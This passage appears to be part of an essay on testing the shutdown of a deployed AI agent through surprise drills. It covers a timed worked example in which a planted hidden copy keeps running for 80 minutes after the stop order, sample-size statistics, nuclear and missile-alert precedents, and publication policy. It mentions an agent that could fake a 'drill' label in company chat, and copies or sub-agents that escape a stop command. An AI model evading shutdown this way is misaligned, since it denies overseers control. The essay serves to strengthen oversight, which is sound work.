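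The exercise director, two outside observers, one manager at each cloud company and the 40 customers know the date. The on-call staff know only that a drill will happen sometime in the quarter.

#### The night of the drill

At 3:10 on a Sunday morning, the monitor raises its usual alarm because an agent appears to have changed a supplier's bank details without approval. The supplier is invented and the account is at a test bank, but the alarm doesn't mention a drill. The engineer on call acknowledges the alarm at 3:16 and learns from the next message that this is a drill. Every later message begins with the word "drill".

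This arrangement measures how quickly a surprised engineer answers, without letting anyone believe for hours that customers' money is disappearing. But everyone knows from 3:16 onwards that no real money is at stake, so they probably decide faster than they would in an emergency.

The organisers have prepared four injects:

1. At 3:18, a "customer" reports three payments to an account that nobody recognises.
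2. At 3:25, the executive who may order a stop doesn't answer the telephone, and staff have to find the deputy.
3. At 3:45, cloud A announces that its control panel has failed, so staff have to arrange the stop by telephone.
4. At 3:58, a "large customer" demands an exemption because its payroll is half finished.

The engineer declares an emergency at 3:22. The deputy answers quickly but doesn't know that she is allowed to order a stop without the executive, and spends ten minutes trying to reach him. She gives the order at 3:41. The developer's own interface stops serving the 24 customers at 3:44, and cloud A follows at 3:55. Cloud B's night desk, working without a script, takes until 4:06 because it can't find the right account. Staff refuse the exemption and report at 4:10 that the agent has stopped everywhere.

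A second team, which had no part in the shutdown, then searches for anything still running. At 5:21 it notices chips on the old cluster that are billed to a finished project. It stops the hidden copy at 5:30, completes its search, and confirms the shutdown at 5:52. The observers check these times against customers' and cloud companies' records, so the result doesn't depend on the developer's control panel.

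| Event | Clock time | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First valid warning | 3:10 | – | – |
| Declaration | 3:22 | 15 min after the warning | 12 min: pass |
| Order to stop | 3:41 | 10 min after the declaration | 19 min: fail |
| Last action by the system | 5:30 | 30 min after the order | 109 min: fail |
| Independent confirmation | 5:52 | 30 min after the last action | 22 min: pass |
| Time to confirmed stop | – | 85 min in total | 162 min: fail |

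Without the hidden copy, the organisers would have recorded the last action at 4:06, only 25 minutes after the order, and marked that step as passed. The staff's announcement at 4:10 would have looked like a success too. Instead, the copy kept answering questions for another 80 minutes.

#### After the drill

The late order is easy to fix. The developer writes down that the deputy may decide alone, tells her so, and checks with a phone call one night the following week. This is worth doing because, at 2,000 payments a minute, the nine-minute overrun would have meant 18,000 more payments.

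The hidden copy takes more work to address. Adding the old cluster to the list of places to search covers only the hiding place the organisers chose. Somebody also has to find out why the cluster was missing from the list and look for others like it. The organisers then have to hide the next copy somewhere else, because the next search will start at the old cluster.

The after-action report gives each finding an owner and a deadline, and the finding stays open until a repeat test succeeds. Cloud B's slow night desk belongs in the report. The step met its target without the hidden copy, but a few more minutes of searching would have caused a failure.

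The observers also judge whether the evidence justified stopping the agent. If the organisers supply a harmless explanation instead of the three strange payments, a team that stops the agent anyway fails, even if it acted quickly.

Cutting off 40 customers tests each route to the agent but not the full load. A command that reaches a few copies in four minutes might take much longer to reach thousands. Those 40 customers can also use the drill to test their fallbacks and score them separately.

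### What repeated success proves

Say the developer repairs these problems and passes the next 12 monthly drills. A year without a failure sounds convincing, but it's weak statistical evidence. If each drill fails with probability p, the chance of passing all 12 is (1 − p)¹². With a failure rate of 22%, that chance is still about 5%:

0.78¹² ≈ 0.05

Statisticians would therefore put the upper limit on the failure rate at 22%, with 95% confidence. The true rate may be far lower, but 12 successes can't show that it is. The same calculation gives these limits for other numbers of drills:

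| Drills in a row without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5% takes 59 drills without a failure, or almost five years at one a month. A single failure raises the number to 93. Surgeons face the same problem when they estimate the risk of an operation that has not yet killed anyone. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) remind them of a shortcut in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. If more than 30 patients have had the operation without a complication, the upper limit on the risk is about 3 divided by the number of patients. For 12 drills the shortcut gives 25%, which is slightly too high.

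*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues against this kind of caution, because a deliberately pessimistic figure can lead to bad decisions later, and says an estimate should use everything people already know. Suppose the developer knew that similar switches fail about once in 50 tests, and gave that knowledge the weight of 50 earlier tests. After 12 successes, its best estimate of the failure rate would be 1/62, or 1.6%. If it had started by treating every failure rate as equally likely, its estimate would be 1/14, or 7%.

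The objection is sound for equipment with a long record. AI developers have no such record for their shutdowns, and a company that picks its own starting assumption will be tempted to pick a flattering one. It can publish its best estimate if it explains the assumption and gives the upper limit next to it.

#### Why a change resets the evidence

The calculation requires the drills to be independent and the chance of failure to stay the same (O'Reilly, *Statistics for Business*). Neither condition holds for long at an AI company. If the developer replaces cloud B with another company after the ninth drill, the first nine successes are still good evidence about the alarm, the decision rights and the developer's own interface, but not about the new company's night desk. That desk has passed only three drills and could still have a failure rate of 63%.

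The developer therefore needs to record which parts of the system each drill used, because a single count of successes would hide that some parts have passed 12 tests and others three. Earlier drills are more relevant to a new version of the agent if staff stop it with the same command, and less relevant if it can start sub-agents that the command doesn't reach.

Twelve drills with the same team at the same hour aren't independent. They are closer to one drill repeated 12 times, and they don't test how another team would respond on a Saturday night. Nuclear plants also get few independent trials. A plant holds an exercise every two years and may test a particular kind of emergency at full scale only once in an eight-year cycle. A single exercise can reveal faults but can't establish a failure rate.

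A developer can run 59 proof tests of the switch itself within weeks. Full drills with people, partners and customers take too many resources to repeat that often, so the developer will have to accept the uncertainty that leaves.

### When the drill causes the emergency

The Chernobyl accident began during a safety test. Engineers wanted to know whether, after a power cut, the turbine's remaining spin could power the cooling pumps until the diesel generators took over. They planned the test for the afternoon of 25 April 1986, but the grid needed the reactor's output, and the delay left the test to a night shift that had barely prepared for it.

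The test instructions required a thermal power of at least 700 megawatts. Soon after midnight the power fell almost to zero, and the operators withdrew most of the control rods but could raise it only to about 200 megawatts. They went ahead with the test anyway. They had also disabled several protections, including one that would have shut down the reactor as the test began. At 1:23 a.m. somebody pressed the emergency shutdown button. The descending rods had graphite sections that briefly strengthened the reaction at the bottom of the core, and the reactor exploded seconds later.

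International experts first blamed mainly the operators, but in 1992 they shifted much of the blame to the reactor's design. Engineers at another Soviet plant had noticed the effect of the rods in 1983, but nobody had told the operators at Chernobyl. The flaw might have caused an accident on another night, but the test brought the reactor into the state in which the flaw was most dangerous, and the people running the test had no firm rule requiring them to abandon it if the power fell too low.

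Hawaii's false missile alert on 13 January 2018 came from a drill that a participant took for real. According to an investigation by the Federal Communications Commission, a supervisor at the state's emergency agency started an unannounced drill during a change of shift and played a recorded warning over the telephone. The recording began and ended with the word "exercise", repeated three times, but also contained the sentence "This is not a drill." The supervisor of the incoming shift had thought the drill was for the outgoing shift.

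During a drill, an officer who said he never heard the word "exercise" sent a real alert at 8:07 a.m. to phones across the state, telling people to take shelter from an incoming missile. The software's confirmation prompt had the same wording for real alerts and tests, and nobody else had to approve the alert. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones, partly because it had not prepared one in advance.

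Both cases suggest safeguards for an AI shutdown drill:

- Write down beforehand the conditions under which the drill ends, such as errors among customers who aren't taking part, and let any participant end it.
- Postpone the drill if it slips to people who haven't prepared to run it. This applies to the organisers, since the on-call staff are meant to be surprised.
- Keep every protection working, or replace it for the duration, and have someone check afterwards that staff have restored it.
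- Begin every message after the first alarm with the word "drill", and never include a sentence that contradicts it.
- Make the drill controls look different from the real ones, and require a second person for any stop that goes beyond the labelled copies.
- Test the restart first, and write the message of correction to customers before the drill begins.

Labelling messages as part of a drill also creates a risk, because an attacker, or an agent that can write in the company's chat, could announce that a real emergency is a drill. Staff therefore need to be able to confirm a drill through a channel that the system under test can't influence, such as a phone call to the exercise director. If nobody answers, they should treat the emergency as real.

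### Drills as theatre

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke studied plans for cleaning up huge oil spills at sea, evacuating part of Long Island after a nuclear accident, and surviving a nuclear war. He called them "fantasy documents" because organisations had no relevant experience to base them on, and wrote them largely to persuade the public, and themselves, that they had the danger under control. A drill can serve the same purpose. For example, a company might choose an emergency it can handle, tell everyone the date, and show the successful result to customers.

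The nuclear record supports part of this complaint. The NRC wrote about dress rehearsals because it knew that they would raise plants' scores. An average success rate of 96% doesn't show whether plants are very good at emergencies or the exercises are too easy. Finding a fault also doesn't guarantee that it will be repaired. At Salem, a test had caught a faulty breaker six months before the failures of February 1983.

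Drills are harder to stage for show when they are unannounced and copies of the system are hidden, because staff can't rehearse finding copies whose location they don't know. Outside observers help if they choose the date and the hiding places. If they only watch a scenario the company wrote, they can confirm only that the company followed its script. In the worked example, the customers' records would also have exposed a false claim about when the service stopped.

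The United States is reducing some of this outside scrutiny of nuclear plants. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that by 2028 the plants' operators will take over from the NRC in leading the mock attacks that test the plants' guards, while the NRC observes. Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* describes a wider proposed overhaul that would cut routine inspections from 2,018 to 1,245 hours a year.

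The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule proposed in July 2026, would also stop requiring plants to have every part of their emergency programme reviewed by people with no responsibility for it. The NRC considers that review redundant because its own oversight has improved. It is also reducing its inspections, which weakens this argument, though it expects the shorter inspections to concentrate more on important areas, including emergency preparedness, and its resident inspectors will stay at every plant. The rule wasn't final in late October, when gHale (2026), in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd*, described a different rule as the first major reactor rule completed under the same presidential order.

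Tracking repairs is the best answer to the criticism that drills are just for show, because a drill that leads to a repair has done some good whatever the motive for holding it. A developer can report how many findings its drills produced, how many it has repaired and retested, and how old the oldest open finding is. If a company's drills never produce findings, they are probably too easy. Managers who punish staff for failed drills will also soon stop seeing findings.

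None of this fully answers Clarke's deeper objection, which was to plans for disasters that nobody can control. A developer may become excellent at stopping its agent on its own servers and with two cloud partners but still be unable to stop copies run from stolen weights. If it advertises the drill as proof that it can shut down its AI, the drill becomes part of a fantasy document. The developer can avoid this by stating next to each result which copies the drill couldn't cover.

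### What to publish

Publishing results makes it harder for a company to ignore a failure and lets customers judge how much to rely on the service, but it could also help attackers. If the full table from the worked example appeared online, they would learn that cloud B's night desk is slow, that nobody watches the old test cluster, and that an attack at 3 a.m. on a Sunday could run for at least two hours.

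The NRC divides its results by subject. It publishes the scores for emergency preparedness but withholds the security indicator, so that a possible adversary learns nothing useful from it. AI developers can't copy this division directly, because the same shutdown may be the response to an accident, a thief or a hostile model. They can divide the results by level of detail instead:

| Who sees it | What they see |
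|---|---|
| The public | Date, whether staff had notice, each target with a pass or fail, number of hidden copies planted and found, number of open findings |
| Customers and cloud partners | The times for their own part of the shutdown, and what they need to repair |
| Regulator or outside assessor | Everything, including exact times, locations and the full after-action report |

Under this division, the public would learn that the developer missed its target time for the system's last action and needed a second team to find the one planted copy. An attacker would learn that the developer is slow, but not where the delay occurs. Some attackers could have guessed that already, and a determined one can test the response by causing a small incident. The developer can publish the specific weakness after repairing it and retesting, which would also help other companies look for the same fault.

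A public pass rate, like the nuclear score, tempts operators to hold easier drills. Publishing each drill's conditions next to its result reduces that temptation. Readers can then see that a company with ten passes out of ten always announced its drills, while another with six out of ten drilled at night and hid copies in new places. The second company has probably learned more about its off switch, but a journalist or customer comparing only the pass rates would prefer the first.
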